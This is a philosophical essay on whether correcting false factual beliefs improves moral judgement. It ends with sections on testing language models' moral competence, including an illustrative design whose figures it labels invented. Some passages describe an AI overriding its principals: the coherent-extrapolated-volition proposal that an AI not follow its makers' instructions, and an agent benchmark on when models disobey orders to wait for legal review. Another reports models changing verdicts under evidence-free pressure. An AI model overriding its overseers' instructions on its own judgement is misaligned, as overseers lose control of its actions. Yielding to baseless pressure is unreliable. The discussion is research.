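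C. S. Lewis denied that this kind of change is a moral achievement. As his mousetrap comparison implied, he thought that giving up the belief in witches might be a great advance in knowledge, but that no longer executing them was not a moral advance. He did believe in moral progress, and had said a page earlier that some reformers understood morality better than their neighbours did.

### An unchanged principle

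Lewis makes the point in a few sentences. Written out in full, the argument needs three premises:

1. Someone who corrects a verdict on the facts keeps the same moral principle, and was wrong before only about a fact.
2. Moral judgement consists in holding principles and applying them to the facts as one believes them to be.
3. She applied her principle correctly both before and after the correction.
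4. So her moral judgement is no better than it was, and only her information has improved.

Lewis's comparison of moral mistakes with mistakes in arithmetic shows why the argument is appealing. A cashier who reads a smudged 7 as a 1 will get the wrong total even if she adds perfectly. If a colleague tells her it is a 7, she will get the right total, but she won't be adding any better than before.

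One can accept this conclusion and still think the correction matters a great deal. In *The Evolution of Moral Progress*, Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell distinguish a change that makes the world morally better from moral progress in what they call the robust sense. Deadly infectious diseases have declined enormously over the past century. A natural change in the environment that wiped out the microbes would have been just as good for the people who survived, but it would be strange to call it moral progress. Their harder example is the murder rate in Europe, which has fallen about fiftyfold since 1450. If it first fell because kings punished killers and merchants found peace profitable, people may at that stage have killed less without thinking any differently about killing.

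On their account, robust moral progress requires people to use or improve their moral capacities, such as moral reasoning or sympathy. They also allow a looser sense, in which people must bring about the change but may have any motive. In 212, the emperor Caracalla extended Roman citizenship to the free men of the empire. Some historians suspect that he wanted taxes or recruits. If so, his edict was moral progress only in the looser sense.

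The end of executions for sorcery saved innocent people, whatever caused it. Whether it was also progress in the robust sense depends on why judges stopped believing in sorcery. Lewis is right about them if they stopped because learned opinion about nature had changed. But his argument takes the loss of belief as given, so it overlooks the possibility that some judges gave up the belief because they had begun to worry about what they were doing to the accused.

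### Noticing which facts matter

Nobody collects all the facts before making a moral judgement. People attend to a few and ignore the rest, and some philosophers think that much of being good at moral judgement is selecting the right facts to attend to. This is an objection to the second premise, that moral judgement starts once the facts are established.

Iris Murdoch gave the best-known example in *The Sovereignty of Good* (1970). A mother feels that her son has married beneath him. She finds her daughter-in-law good-hearted but unpolished, noisy and tiresomely juvenile, though the mother always behaves beautifully towards her. In time the mother reflects that she may be snobbish and is certainly jealous, and she decides to look again. She comes to see the younger woman as spontaneous and delightfully youthful. Murdoch lets us suppose that the couple have emigrated or that the daughter-in-law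 has died, so the mother has no new behaviour to go on, and she has not adopted a new principle. If her judgement has still improved, moral judgement includes more than the second premise allows.

Murdoch's example works only if the mother's later view is more accurate. If she had talked herself into admiring an unpleasant woman, she would have become kinder without seeing her more clearly. This requirement makes the example more useful here, because it means that looking again is a way of getting something right, and that jealousy can stop a person from getting it right.

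Barbara Herman reached a similar conclusion from Kant's ethics in *The Practice of Moral Judgment* (1985). Kant asks people to test the principle they are about to act on, which he calls a maxim, by asking whether everyone could act on it. The test covers only what the maxim mentions. Suppose a dealer buys a painting cheaply from an old man and thinks of himself as getting a good price. If he hasn't noticed that the old man is confused, his maxim will leave that out and pass. Herman therefore holds that people need *rules of moral salience*, mostly learned in childhood, which pick out the features of a situation that call for moral thought. Under these rules, the seller's confusion is something the dealer has to take into account, though the rules don't determine what he should do. *Rethinking our Maxims* (2001) accepts that nobody could be virtuous without such habits of awareness, and argues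 that Kantians will have to revise their idea of a maxim considerably to make room for them.

In *Cautio Criminalis* (1631), the Jesuit Friedrich Spee accepted that witches existed but argued that the courts were condemning innocent people, because almost anyone would confess under torture. He had no better information about sorcery than the judges, and he agreed with them that the guilty deserved punishment. Unlike them, he thought the important fact was how the courts obtained confessions.

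Good judgement also involves knowing which factual claims to doubt. A cashier who is allowed to keep any surplus ought to add the column again if her total shows fifty pounds too much in the till. A factory owner who hears that the fumes are harmless to his workers has the same reason to check, because believing the claim would save him money. But people often check only what they don't want to hear, as supporters and opponents of the death penalty did with conflicting research on deterrence. Someone who does this may apply a sound principle correctly to the claims he accepts and still judge badly, because he checked them selectively.

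A defender of Lewis could reply that noticing and checking are part of applying a principle. That would protect the second premise, but the third would often be false. The dealer who missed the old man's confusion, for example, would not have applied his principle correctly. Either way, Lewis's conclusion holds only for people who noticed and checked what they should have but were still wrong.

None of this gives much credit to the participants in correction experiments. The students did not have to discover that the conviction of innocent people was worth thinking about, because they were given an essay about it. If that fact changed their verdicts, they could recognise its relevance when someone pointed it out. That is part of moral judgement, but it is easier than what Spee did.

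### False beliefs that institutions spread

The first premise describes the old mistake as purely factual. That description can be true of the belief and still omit why people held it.

Buchanan (2009), in *Philosophy and public policy*, criticises practical ethics for neglecting how false factual beliefs subvert morality, so that decent people do terrible things in good conscience. According to *Mormonism, Liberalism, and Social Epistemology* (2004), a Times and Seasons blog post on his work, his examples include the scientists and teachers who lent their authority to Nazi ideology, and the parents, teachers and ministers in the segregated American South who taught children that white people were superior. Buchanan does not conclude that everyone should check everything independently. People know far more by relying on specialists than they could find out alone, and a child who believes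 what every adult in town tells her is not being careless.

But schools and churches kept repeating the belief, and it suited the people who ran them. Buchanan and Levinson, in *Theories of Ideology*, draw on the philosopher Raymond Geuss, who pointed out that one can criticise an ideology for being false, for what it does or for how it arose. Telling one Southern child the truth corrects her false belief, and a good library may be enough to do that. Stopping the school from teaching the same thing to the next class takes people who are willing to fight the school board. So Lewis may be right that a particular child has only gained information and still be wrong about her society, where the correction depended on other people's moral effort.

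Buchanan and Powell also give a reason to doubt that the principle stays the same while the facts change. They argue that a morality which includes outsiders is a kind of luxury, widespread and stable only where conditions are favourable, and that it can erode if life becomes harsh again or if enough people believe that it has. A government that falsely announces that a minority is spreading disease may therefore reduce the number of people citizens think they owe anything to, as well as supplying a false premise for a principle they already hold. If the truth comes out and citizens start to care about the minority again, they have regained their earlier principles as well as corrected their factual beliefs.

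### Can someone understand justice and not see injustice?

Buchanan's *When Knowing What Is Just and Being Committed to Achieving It Is Not Enough* (2021) describes people whose principles are sound but who are mistaken about their society. Some are too optimistic about how much progress towards justice it has made, and others are too pessimistic about how much it could make. Both groups help to keep injustice going, even though they may firmly grasp what justice requires and be committed to achieving it.

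The political philosopher Rainer Forst doubts that such people exist. In *Knowing What Justice Means and Being Committed to It* (2021), he argues that knowing what justice means includes being able to recognise an unjust practice as unjust. He gives the example of people who believe that justice is done once everybody has the same legal rights, and who ignore the circumstances that prevent some from using them. They may think of themselves as egalitarians, but they have misunderstood equality. Forst concludes that their moral beliefs are mistaken as well as their factual ones.

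His example is convincing because it involves a misunderstanding of what equality requires. It is harder to agree with him about someone who reads an official report and wrongly concludes that banks no longer discriminate in lending. No single loan refusal would have shown her the truth, since the pattern can be detected only by comparing thousands of applications. She could understand discrimination perfectly well and still be misled by bad statistics. Forst assumes, as he thinks Buchanan does, that the injustice is clearly visible to anyone who isn't deluded. Where that is so, missing it counts against a person's grasp of justice, but a great deal of injustice is visible only in figures that most people never see.

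Forst's reply about the pessimists is stronger. Buchanan describes people who think that humans are inherently selfish and that attempts to reduce inequality always backfire. Forst thinks these people hold a libertarian principle that includes their view of human nature, rather than an egalitarian principle that they regretfully believe is unworkable. A stipulation test could help settle this for a particular person by asking her to suppose that redistribution works. If she would then favour it, she holds the egalitarian principle that Buchanan attributes to her. If she would still oppose it, her opposition doesn't depend on her pessimism.

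Buchanan has since argued that evidence may not be enough to shift such beliefs, because ideologies include defences against correction. In *The Ethics of Combatting Pernicious Ideological Beliefs* (2026), he claims that some ideologies damage people's ability to infer what others intend and believe, much as serious mental illness can, and that coercive treatment to restore this ability is justifiable in principle. If he is right about the damage, removing the belief improves moral judgement by restoring an ability people need in order to judge others. But the remedy is alarming, because a court in 1600 would have been confident that the people who denied sorcery were the ones who needed treatment.

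### Ignorance that people choose

Michele Moody-Adams, who doubted Brandt's conclusions about the Hopi, also doubts that a whole culture can be excused on the ground that its members could not have known better. In *Culture, Responsibility, and Affected Ignorance* (1994) she argued that what looks like inability is often *affected ignorance*, a choice not to know what one can and should know. Wieland traces the idea back at least to Thomas Aquinas. Her opponents hold that growing up in a culture can leave a person unable to know that certain acts are wrong, and therefore blameless. According to Benson's reply to her, *Culture and Responsibility*, she thinks the evidence for this is poor because the same evidence could show that people chose to be ignorant.

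If the evidence fits an inability to know and a choice not to know equally well, it establishes neither. A gap in someone's knowledge that is too convenient would establish choice. For example, a slave trader in eighteenth-century Bristol might be able to recite the price of every barrel he ships but never have asked how many captives die on the crossing. He is curious enough to learn his prices, and his culture did not prevent him from reading his own captains' logs, so the best explanation is that he would rather not know.

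Such a man may sincerely hold that it is wrong to kill people for profit. Sometimes he even uses that principle to decide what to avoid learning. *You Oughta Know* argues that people are morally obliged to acquire knowledge when they have access to it and are aware that having it would be enough to make them do the right thing. A man who refuses to find out how a farm treats its pigs, because he knows he would then have to give up bacon, meets both conditions. He avoids the facts precisely because he would draw the correct conclusion from them. Lewis's argument implies that there is nothing wrong with his moral judgement.

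Most people with convenient gaps in their knowledge never chose to have them. *Knowing Better* discusses what the philosopher Charles Mills called white ignorance, white people's tendency not to know about the racial injustice they benefit from. The paper argues that if the facts are ordinarily and easily knowable, this ignorance can be culpable without being wilful, because it helps to maintain benefits that disadvantage others. Without that condition, people would be to blame for not knowing things that only a specialist could have found out.

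Nomy Arpaly uses the story of Solomon in *Unprincipled Virtue* (2003) to distinguish innocent error from prejudice. Solomon grows up in a small, isolated farming community and believes that women are much worse than men at abstract thought. None of the women he knows does any abstract thinking, and everyone around him shares his belief. His belief is false but reasonable given his limited evidence. Then he goes to university, where he meets many women who are good at abstract thought. If he now changes his mind, his earlier belief was probably an honest mistake. If he keeps believing it despite this evidence, he is irrational, most likely because of some ill will towards women.

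Solomon's belief has the same content throughout, so the content cannot show whether he is prejudiced. His response to contrary evidence is much more informative, though not conclusive, since people can cling just as stubbornly to morally neutral beliefs, such as the ones about firefighters. Solomon's stubbornness would look worse if he readily gave up his other mistaken beliefs.

How a correction happens can therefore matter more than the correction itself. Suppose the slave trader hears the death figures because a campaigner reads them out in the street, while his partner finds them because he has started to feel uneasy and opens the logs. Both men give up the trade. They hold the same beliefs and give the same verdict, but only the partner has improved at the part of moral judgement where both were failing.

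### Errors that are nobody's fault

It would be unfair to treat every mistaken verdict as a sign of bad character. For example, from the 1950s many doctors and childcare manuals told parents to lay babies on their fronts, partly for fear that a baby on its back would choke on vomit. Sleeping on the front actually makes sudden infant death more likely. A mother in 1965 who followed the advice, and thought her neighbour irresponsible for ignoring it, was relying on the principle that parents should protect a baby from avoidable danger. She had asked the right people, the belief did not flatter her or save her any trouble, and she changed her practice as soon as the advice changed.

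Lewis's argument applies to her. She cared about the right thing both before and after her verdict changed, and what she learned was a fact about babies. If her moral judgement improved because her verdict did, then she was a worse mother in 1965 than a careless mother today who has happened to see a poster.

The experts are a less simple case. Ruth Gilbert and colleagues reviewed the old studies in *Infant sleeping position and the sudden infant death syndrome* (2005) and concluded that the evidence available by 1970 already showed that sleeping on the front was probably harmful. They estimated that acting on it might have prevented more than 10,000 deaths in Britain alone. Nobody seems to have wanted to avoid the truth, but the results were scattered over separate studies and no one had put them together. One might call that a lack of diligence in people whose job was to give advice on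 which lives depended, but it is very different from the slave trader's silence about his captains' logs.

### What a fully informed person would want

Some philosophers tie morality to information much more closely than Lewis did, defining what is right, or what is good for someone, as what people would approve of or want if they were fully informed. If one of these theories is true, correcting a relevant false belief brings a person nearer to the standpoint that determines what is right or good.

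Roderick Firth proposed in *Ethical Absolutism and the Ideal Observer* (1952) that to call an act right is to say, roughly, that any ideal observer would approve of it. The ideal observer knows every non-moral fact and can imagine all of them vividly at once. Firth also required the observer to be disinterested, dispassionate and consistent, because someone could know everything and still favour their own family.

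Richard Brandt, who had failed to find a factual difference behind the Hopi view of birds, relied more heavily on information alone. In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), he called a desire rational if it would survive "cognitive psychotherapy", his term for repeatedly and vividly confronting the relevant facts. A man who fears all dogs because one bit him as a child might lose the fear this way. But if somebody's wish to humiliate others survived the treatment, Brandt would have to call it rational.

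In *Moral Realism* (1986), Peter Railton asked what an informed person would want for her uninformed self. His example is Lonnie, a traveller in a foreign country who feels ill and craves milk, not knowing that he is dehydrated and that milk would make him worse. A fully informed Lonnie would want the ill Lonnie to want clear fluids. Framing the question this way avoids the difficulty that the informed Lonnie might not need a drink himself. Michael Smith used the same device in *The Moral Problem* (1994) but required more than information. He held that a person has reason to do what she would want herself to do if she were fully rational, which includes having no false beliefs and having desires that form a coherent and well-justified whole. Smith thought that people who met this standard would converge on the same desires.

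Critics have asked whether a person could have full information. J. David Velleman pointed out in *Brandt's Definition of "Good"* (1988) that the same facts can affect people differently depending on how they are presented, whether in words, pictures or memories. A table of road deaths and a film of one crash may lead the same person to opposite views on speed limits. If neither is the correct way to present the facts, there may be no single answer to what she would want if she vividly appreciated them.

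Allan Gibbard objects in *Wise Choices, Apt Feelings* (1990) that vivid awareness of the facts can distort a person's desires. An honest official who dwelt long enough on everything a bribe would buy might begin to want the bribe without having learned any reason to take it.

David Sobel asked in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994) how anyone could compare every life open to her. Written reports would not be enough, since some things can be known only by living them. Living the lives one after another would not work either, because each would affect how she experienced the next. For example, part of what it is like to be some Amish people is not knowing what else the world offers, and a person who has already sampled the alternatives cannot have that experience. She could forget each life before starting the next and recover all the memories at the end, but she might still not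 weigh them sensibly. Sobel also worried that an idealised self might regard an ordinary human life with the horror we feel at the thought of severe brain damage, and wish her actual self dead.

Connie Rosati made a related point in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995). How a life feels depends on the character of the person living it, and nobody can be timid and bold at once. Someone who had absorbed the points of view of every possible version of herself would be very different from the person who asked for advice, so it is unclear why her wishes should have any authority over that person.

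These objections seriously weaken the idea of a person who knows everything. They have much less force against the voter who learns that a policy poisons nobody, because she can hold that fact in mind without living another life or becoming a stranger to herself. But the theories were supposed to explain why information matters to moral correctness, and information alone wasn't enough. Firth also had to require impartiality, and Smith coherence. Brandt's account of desire requires neither, so it gives no grounds for objecting to the informed bully.

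### Coherent extrapolated volition

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence, used a standard of this kind to answer what goal people should give to an AI powerful enough to reshape the world. He proposed that the AI should work out what humanity would want under better conditions, and act on that. He did not want it to follow its makers' instructions, because they could be as wrong about morality as people in any other century.

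One of Yudkowsky's conditions is that we knew more. In his example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is in it. The diamond is in box B, so an assistant who understood what Fred wanted would give him box B. That choice is Fred's own, corrected on the facts. Yudkowsky also added several other conditions, which would be unnecessary if false beliefs were the only thing wrong with people's present wishes.

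He asked what we would want if we *thought faster*, thereby conceding that a person can have all the facts and fail to put them together. A woman may know that her charity's wells run dry after two years, and that the charity reports on them after one, without concluding that its success rate means little.

He also asked what we would want if we *were more the people we wished we were*. Here he accepts that knowledge and clear thinking are not enough. A man can understand that his grudge is petty, wish he didn't have it, and have it anyway. The condition corrects him by his own standards, which is attractive but doesn't help when those standards are bad. A soldier who is ashamed of pitying prisoners wishes he were harder, and an extrapolation that granted his wish would make him worse.

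The next condition is that we *had grown up farther together*. It allows for the possibility that people corrected in isolation would still disagree, and that living and arguing with others changes what people value. Whether their values improve depends on who those others are. Confident speakers could sway a simulated society as they can sway a deliberative poll, but they would have much more time to do it.

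Yudkowsky did not assume that everyone's extrapolated wishes would agree, so he leaves room for what is here called basic disagreement. The AI is to act where those wishes cohere, and it should need less agreement to prevent something than to steer humanity towards one narrow future. Smith expected fully rational people to converge, so he would have less need of this precaution.

Yudkowsky's final condition is that the extrapolation should proceed as we would wish it to. This is his largest concession, because it treats the choice of conditions as a value judgement. Somebody has to decide whether being "more the people we wished we were" counts as an improvement, and information about the world can't settle that. Yudkowsky leaves the decision to humanity's own wishes, but the AI has to start with some procedure for working out what those are, and its makers will have chosen that procedure.

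### Relying on other people's facts and on their verdicts

People depend on others for nearly all their factual beliefs, and few of us think less of a parent for trusting a doctor about how a baby should sleep. It seems much odder to take a moral verdict on trust. In *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009), Alison Hills describes Eleanor, who has always enjoyed eating meat and has recently realised that it raises moral questions. She asks a friend instead of thinking them through. The friend tells her that eating meat is wrong, and Eleanor believes it because the friend is usually right about such things.

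Nobody would find it strange if Eleanor had asked her friend how farms treat their animals and then made up her own mind. Instead, she defers to her friend on the moral question itself. In *The Puzzle of Pure Moral Deference* (2009), Sarah McGrath calls this *pure* moral deference, because Eleanor isn't deferring on the ground that her friend knows more about farming. McGrath thinks the oddness of such deference needs explaining, especially by people who believe there are moral facts. If there are, some people should be better than others at finding them, and consulting those people should be as sensible as consulting a doctor.

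Hills explains this by saying that Eleanor may come to know that eating meat is wrong without understanding why. Someone who understands a moral verdict can explain it in her own words and work out what to say about a slightly different case. Eleanor can't work out whether eating oysters is wrong too. She also can't make what happens to the animals her reason for refusing meat, since she doesn't know whether that is what makes eating it wrong. Hills therefore thinks that her refusal lacks part of what makes an act admirable. Taking facts on trust doesn't have these drawbacks. A juror who believes a pathologist about the time of death, for example, still has to think about what it implies for the accused.

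McGrath suggests another explanation, that moral experts are hard to identify. We can check a weather forecaster against the weather, but we can't check a moral adviser without using our own moral judgement, which is what we hoped to avoid. This would explain caution about moral advice in general, but not why Eleanor still seems to be missing something when we are told in the story that her friend is reliable.

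Neither explanation shows that deferring is always a mistake. A father deciding whether his son treated a classmate cruelly may know that he can't judge impartially, and he would be wise to accept a fair-minded teacher's verdict. If he insisted on working it out for himself and got it wrong, the classmate would suffer for it. What Hills values in understanding belongs mostly to the person judging, but a wrong verdict usually harms someone else.

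The contrast with pure deference suggests that Lewis underrates the person who corrects a verdict on the facts. When the voter learned that the policy was harmless, she had to see for herself that this removed her reason for condemning it, and Eleanor did nothing like that. The voter may have been just as good at seeing how facts bear on a verdict before she had the information, as Lewis would insist, but her new verdict, unlike Eleanor's, is the product of her own moral judgement.

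The line between the two is less sharp than it looks in these examples, because somebody has to choose which facts to pass on. If Eleanor's friend told her only about the worst farms in the country, or only about the best, he would have done much of her moral thinking for her without expressing any moral opinion. A friend who picked the facts that matter most would also have done some of it, though well. To judge for herself, Eleanor would at least have to ask what he had left out.

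## Testing whether a model judges better or only knows more

A language model first learns to predict the next word in a huge collection of human writing. If most writers on a subject make the same mistake, a model that predicts them well will make it too. Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) compare this to mathematics in *Discerning What Matters*. A system that perfectly predicted how people answer maths questions would reproduce common errors, such as the belief that multiplying a number always makes it bigger. Similarly, a system that perfectly predicted the verdicts of a witch court in 1600 would have condemned innocent women to be burned.

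Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans (2022) tested models for such borrowed errors with *TruthfulQA*, a set of 817 questions that some people answer wrongly because of a popular misconception. The best model tested answered 58 per cent of the questions truthfully, compared with 94 per cent for people. The largest models were generally the least truthful, which fits the idea that they had learned the misconceptions along with everything else.

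Those models are now several generations old. Kim and Flanigan (2026), in *Right or Wrong, Models Comply*, gave nine later models a thousand two-option factual questions, half from TruthfulQA and half from a test of academic knowledge. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, got 84.7 per cent right. The weakest, Llama-3.2-1B, got 53 per cent, barely better than guessing. These scores combine two tests and come from a choice between two options, so they can't be compared directly with the earlier 58 per cent. A high score on TruthfulQA would also be hard to interpret now, because its questions and answers have been public for years and newer models may have memorised them.

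Later training on human ratings will not remove a misconception that the raters share, as with the evaluator who believed in sorcery.

A model that avoids a shared error will disagree with the majority, and this would lower its score on most tests. *Beyond Verdicts* (Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, 2026) surveyed 69 papers that tested the moral abilities of language models and found that 52 compared the models' verdicts with a reference standard, such as the judgements of crowdworkers or experts. If crowdworkers condemn a practice because they wrongly believe it kills people, a model with truer beliefs will lose marks for judging it permissible.

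Concluding that the model judges better than the crowd would be equally hasty. Kierans, Dutt and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, distinguish predicting how likely a given population is to reach each verdict on a question from validly deriving a verdict by applying the principles of some moral theory to the relevant features of the case. A model can do either task well and the other badly. A model that reasons validly can also disagree with the population, either because the population rejects the theory or because it accepts the theory but is wrong about the facts, and we can't tell which from the verdict alone.

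### Performance and competence

In a 2026 article in *Nature*, Julia Haas and colleagues drew a related distinction between *moral performance*, which is giving morally acceptable answers for whatever reason, and *moral competence*, which is giving them because of the considerations that make them acceptable. A model that advised acquittal in every trial would perform perfectly if it were tested only on witch trials, but the trial of a guilty poisoner would reveal its incompetence.

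*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) traces the terms "competence" and "performance" to the linguist Noam Chomsky, who separated a speaker's knowledge of a language from her use of it. It also says that current models have no moral competence under a stronger definition, which requires motivation, responsibility and concern for others. The definition from the *Nature* article requires only that the right considerations produce the answers.

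One of its co-authors, the philosopher Joshua May, told UAB Reporter (2026), his university's news site, that talk of models' "moral expertise" presumes a capacity that nobody has a test for. He doesn't believe current systems are morally competent, though he thinks future ones might be. The article argues that competence matters in practice because it is probably the best evidence that a model will keep performing well in situations nobody has checked.

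### Three versions of one question

To find out why a model departs from the majority, researchers could put the same case to people and to the model in three versions. This design is this reference's own construction, and its figures are invented. Take the parent who lets a nine-year-old spend half an hour alone in a park. Suppose that most people greatly overestimate how often children come to harm this way, and that good statistics show the true risk. The three versions are:

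- **Bare question:** Is it wrong for the parent to do this?
- **Facts supplied:** the same question, after a short account of the true risk.
- **Premise stipulated:** the same question, after a request to suppose that the risk is as high as most people believe.

The researchers divide a random sample of people into three groups and give each group one version. They give the model every version many times, in separate conversations and in different wordings, and count how often it condemns the parent.

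| | Bare question | Facts supplied | Premise stipulated |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who condemn | 70% | 30% | 72% |
| Model's answers that condemn | 20% | 20% | 70% |
| Difference | 50 points | 10 points | 2 points |

On the bare question, the model looks far more lenient than people. Supplying the facts removes 40 of the 50 points of difference, and only people's verdicts move, as one would expect if the model already had the facts. Stipulating that the park is dangerous hardly changes people's verdicts, since they already believed it, but it raises the model's rate of condemnation from 20 to 70 per cent. So danger does affect the model's verdicts. The model seems to apply much the same principle as people do, that a parent shouldn't expose a child to serious risk, and to differ from them mainly over how risky the park is.

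The 30 per cent figure is an estimate of the people's informed verdict. The model's answer to the bare question was much closer to that estimate than the people's own answer was, so the model would give better advice to someone deciding whether to let a child play in the park. The advice would be better because the model had more accurate information about parks.

That leaves the last ten points. Perhaps some readers did not believe the statistics. Suppose that people who think the park dangerous condemn the parent 72 per cent of the time, and people who accept the true risk do so 20 per cent of the time, like the model. If a share *s* of those who read the facts still think the park dangerous, then

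72*s* + 20(1 − *s*) = 30

and *s* is 10/52, or about 19 per cent. Disbelief in a fifth of the readers would therefore account for the whole remainder.

The researchers can check this by asking readers afterwards how risky they think the park is. If only 5 per cent still think it dangerous, the formula predicts that 22.6 per cent will condemn the parent, and more than seven of the ten points need another explanation. Some people may think a parent should be present whatever the risk, and the model may give that idea less weight. That part of the disagreement would be basic, unless it came from some other fact the researchers had left out.

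### Other possible results

If the people's figures stay at 70, 30 and 72 per cent, other results for the model would suggest different explanations.

| Bare question | Facts supplied | Premise stipulated | Likeliest explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 70% | The model shares people's principle and has truer beliefs |
| 20% | 20% | 20% | The model's verdict doesn't depend on the danger |
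| 70% | 30% | 72% | The model shares people's principle and their mistake |
| 70% | 70% | 72% | The model repeats the popular verdict whatever the facts are |

A model that condemns the parent 20 per cent of the time in every version would nearly agree with people who had read the facts. Researchers who left out the stipulation would therefore conclude that the model was only better informed, even though it would also usually excuse the parent in a truly dangerous park. It might be applying a principle that parents may take whatever risks they like with their children. Most people would think that principle worse than their own, though in another case they might come to think the model's principle was better. Deciding which principle is better takes moral argument, because the percentages can only show that the principles differ.

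If 68 per cent of people still condemned the parent after accepting the true risk, their verdict would hardly depend on danger, and the model's better information about danger would be irrelevant.

Asking people and the model to suppose only one level of risk may also miss a difference in their judgments. Both might condemn the parent if one child in a hundred came to harm and excuse the parent if one in ten million did, but switch at quite different risks in between. Researchers could find where each switches by asking them to suppose a series of risks.

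Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026), in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, used a series of this kind to test nine leading models as agents in three invented jobs. In one, the agent monitors an industrial site and detects a chemical leak, but has orders to wait for a legal review before intervening. The threatened damage rises in five steps, from a contained breach to the poisoning of a wildlife reserve and a nearby school. As the harm grows, a model may reasonably switch from waiting to intervening, but it should not switch back and forth. Anyone can check for this without deciding how much damage justifies disobeying the order.

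### How the figures can mislead

A model trained to correct misinformation may answer that parks are safer than stipulated and then judge the parent by the real risk. Suppose that 40 per cent of its answers do this, and 20 per cent of those condemn the parent, while 70 per cent of the answers that accept the stipulation do so. The overall rate of condemnation will be 0.4 × 20 + 0.6 × 70 = 50 per cent, which understates how often the model condemns the parent when it accepts the stipulated danger. As with the students who read about Julie and Mark, researchers should ask what each respondent took to be true in the story and exclude the answers that judged the real park.

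Developers may also have trained the model to avoid condemning private individuals, or to set out both sides of any dispute. Its 20 per cent on the bare question would then reflect a general reluctance to condemn. Researchers can test for this by adding a case that nearly everyone condemns, such as a parent who leaves a toddler beside a motorway. Training does not by itself count against a model's competence, since people also learn their morals from others. But if a developer has trained the model to give one fixed verdict on children in parks, its answer is not evidence of how it weighs danger.

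Famous cases pose a further problem, because a model may have memorised later judgments of them. Modern books treat the witch trials as an injustice, and a model trained on those books can condemn the trials without connecting that verdict to the fact that sorcery kills nobody. Haas and colleagues call this the *facsimile problem*. According to UAB Reporter, they want new questions for models, because models have already been trained on the ones psychologists devised for people and on published commentary about the answers.

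A model can't recall a published verdict on an invented practice, but nobody can hold true or false beliefs about a practice that doesn't exist. The researchers therefore need real cases, which can show that the model knows more than people do, and invented cases, which can show whether its verdict follows the facts when it has no published verdict to copy.

Differences in wording are harder to avoid, since the three versions can't all use the same words. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) reports tests of four models on 2,939 personal conflicts, which people had posted on an internet forum to ask whether they were in the wrong. Small edits, such as changing a trivial detail, altered 7.5 per cent of the verdicts, little more than the variation when the models answered the same question again. Retelling the conflict from another point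 of view altered 24.3 per cent. Verdicts also changed a great deal with the form of the request, for instance whether the models had to give their explanation before or after the verdict.

The models in that study date from 2024 and 2025, but newer ones have the same problem. Libert and colleagues found that paraphrasing a scenario could change how often a model took a given action by as much as 99 percentage points. A model that condemns the parent 20 per cent of the time might therefore always do so in one wording out of five and never in the other four. Running each wording another thousand times would then make the figure look more precise without making it more informative. The researchers need to test many wordings of every version and report how much the results vary between them.

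Researchers should also keep the point of view and answer format the same across versions, and include a version with an irrelevant extra paragraph. If a paragraph about the number of trees in the park changes the verdict as much as one about accidents does, the model is not responding to the danger. Haas and colleagues recommend a similar approach for tests of competence in general. Lying to one's spouse is more acceptable when it is for a surprise party, but not when it happens on a Monday, and a competent model's verdicts should reflect that.

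### Pressure without evidence

A paragraph of statistics usually cites an authority, and a model might change its verdict because of the authority rather than the statistics. Kim and Flanigan tested how much nine models from 2024 and 2025 defer to authority alone. They preceded each two-option question with a note saying, for example, that leading experts or a near-unanimous majority had chosen option B. The notes gave no reasons, and some recommended the correct answer while others recommended the wrong one. The moral questions came from a published benchmark that labels one answer to each question as correct.

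A model with good judgement should be easier to push towards a right answer than away from one, and on factual questions the models were. With the most strongly worded notes, they gave up a wrong answer 40.2 per cent of the time when the note recommended the right one, and gave up a right answer 31.8 per cent of the time when it recommended the wrong one. Kim and Flanigan divided the first rate by the second for each model, and the nine ratios averaged 1.58. On moral questions the two rates were 36.8 and 37.1 per cent, and the ratios averaged 1.04. Kim and Flanigan concluded that models judging moral questions cannot distinguish helpful from misleading pressure.

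The models' accuracy on the moral questions weakens this conclusion. Before any pressure, they chose the labelled answer 50.3 per cent of the time on average, and guessing would have given 50. Suppose a model's answers to 1,000 such questions have no connection with the labels. About 500 will match by luck. A note counts as misleading if it contradicts a matching answer and as helpful if it contradicts any other. But the model has no better grounds for the matching answers than for the rest, so it should change its answer equally often in both groups. If it does so 37 per cent of the time, it will change 185 answers in each group, and the ratio will be 1. It would be 1 however well the model handled pressure on moral questions it could answer.

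The factual questions provide some support for this explanation. A model that is guessing should have a ratio near 1, and Llama-3.2-1B, which was also close to guessing on these questions, had a ratio of 1.05. GPT-4o, the most accurate model, had a ratio of 3.26. Accuracy isn't the only influence, since two models that got over 70 per cent of the facts right had ratios below 1.

Kim and Flanigan tried to rule out ambiguous questions by looking only at those on which at least seven of the nine models agreed. The ratio for moral questions was still close to 1, at 0.94. However, their counts imply that even on these questions the models' answers matched the labels only about 51 per cent of the time, so the check doesn't remove the difficulty. It is odd that the models agreed with one another so often but matched the labels no more often than chance. The labels, or the way the researchers turned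 the benchmark into two-option questions, may partly explain this. A fairer test would use moral questions that the models usually answer correctly without any note.

The size of the effect doesn't depend on the labels. On average the models changed more than a third of their moral answers in response to a strongly worded note that contained no evidence, though GPT-4o changed only about one in seven. The three-version design therefore needs a control in which experts give an opinion about the parent but no facts. Reading the model's reasoning would not adequately replace this control. When Kim and Flanigan asked the models to reason briefly before answering, misleading notes changed the models' moral answers more often, 50.7 per cent of the time instead of 37.1. In most of the changed moral answers they examined, the model had used the note's claim in its own argument.

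### Choosing which facts to check

Whoever writes the version that supplies the facts has already decided that the risk of harm matters and the number of trees does not. If selecting the right facts is part of moral judgement, as Murdoch and Herman thought, the writer has done some of the judging for the respondents. A fourth task should leave the selection to the respondent. The researchers describe an invented case in a page of ordinary detail, most of it irrelevant, and offer to answer any three of twenty questions before they ask for a verdict. The questions might include how often children come to harm in this park, whether the boy knows his way home, where his mother has gone and what day of the week it is.

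The researchers can use respondents' own verdicts to score the questions they choose to ask. Stipulating the danger raised the model's rate of condemnation by 50 points, so by its own standards the risk is well worth asking about. If changing the day never alters its verdict, a question about the day is not useful. Someone who asks where the mother has gone may be judging her motives, and the researchers can find out by stipulating different errands. They don't need a panel of experts to decide in advance which facts are morally relevant.

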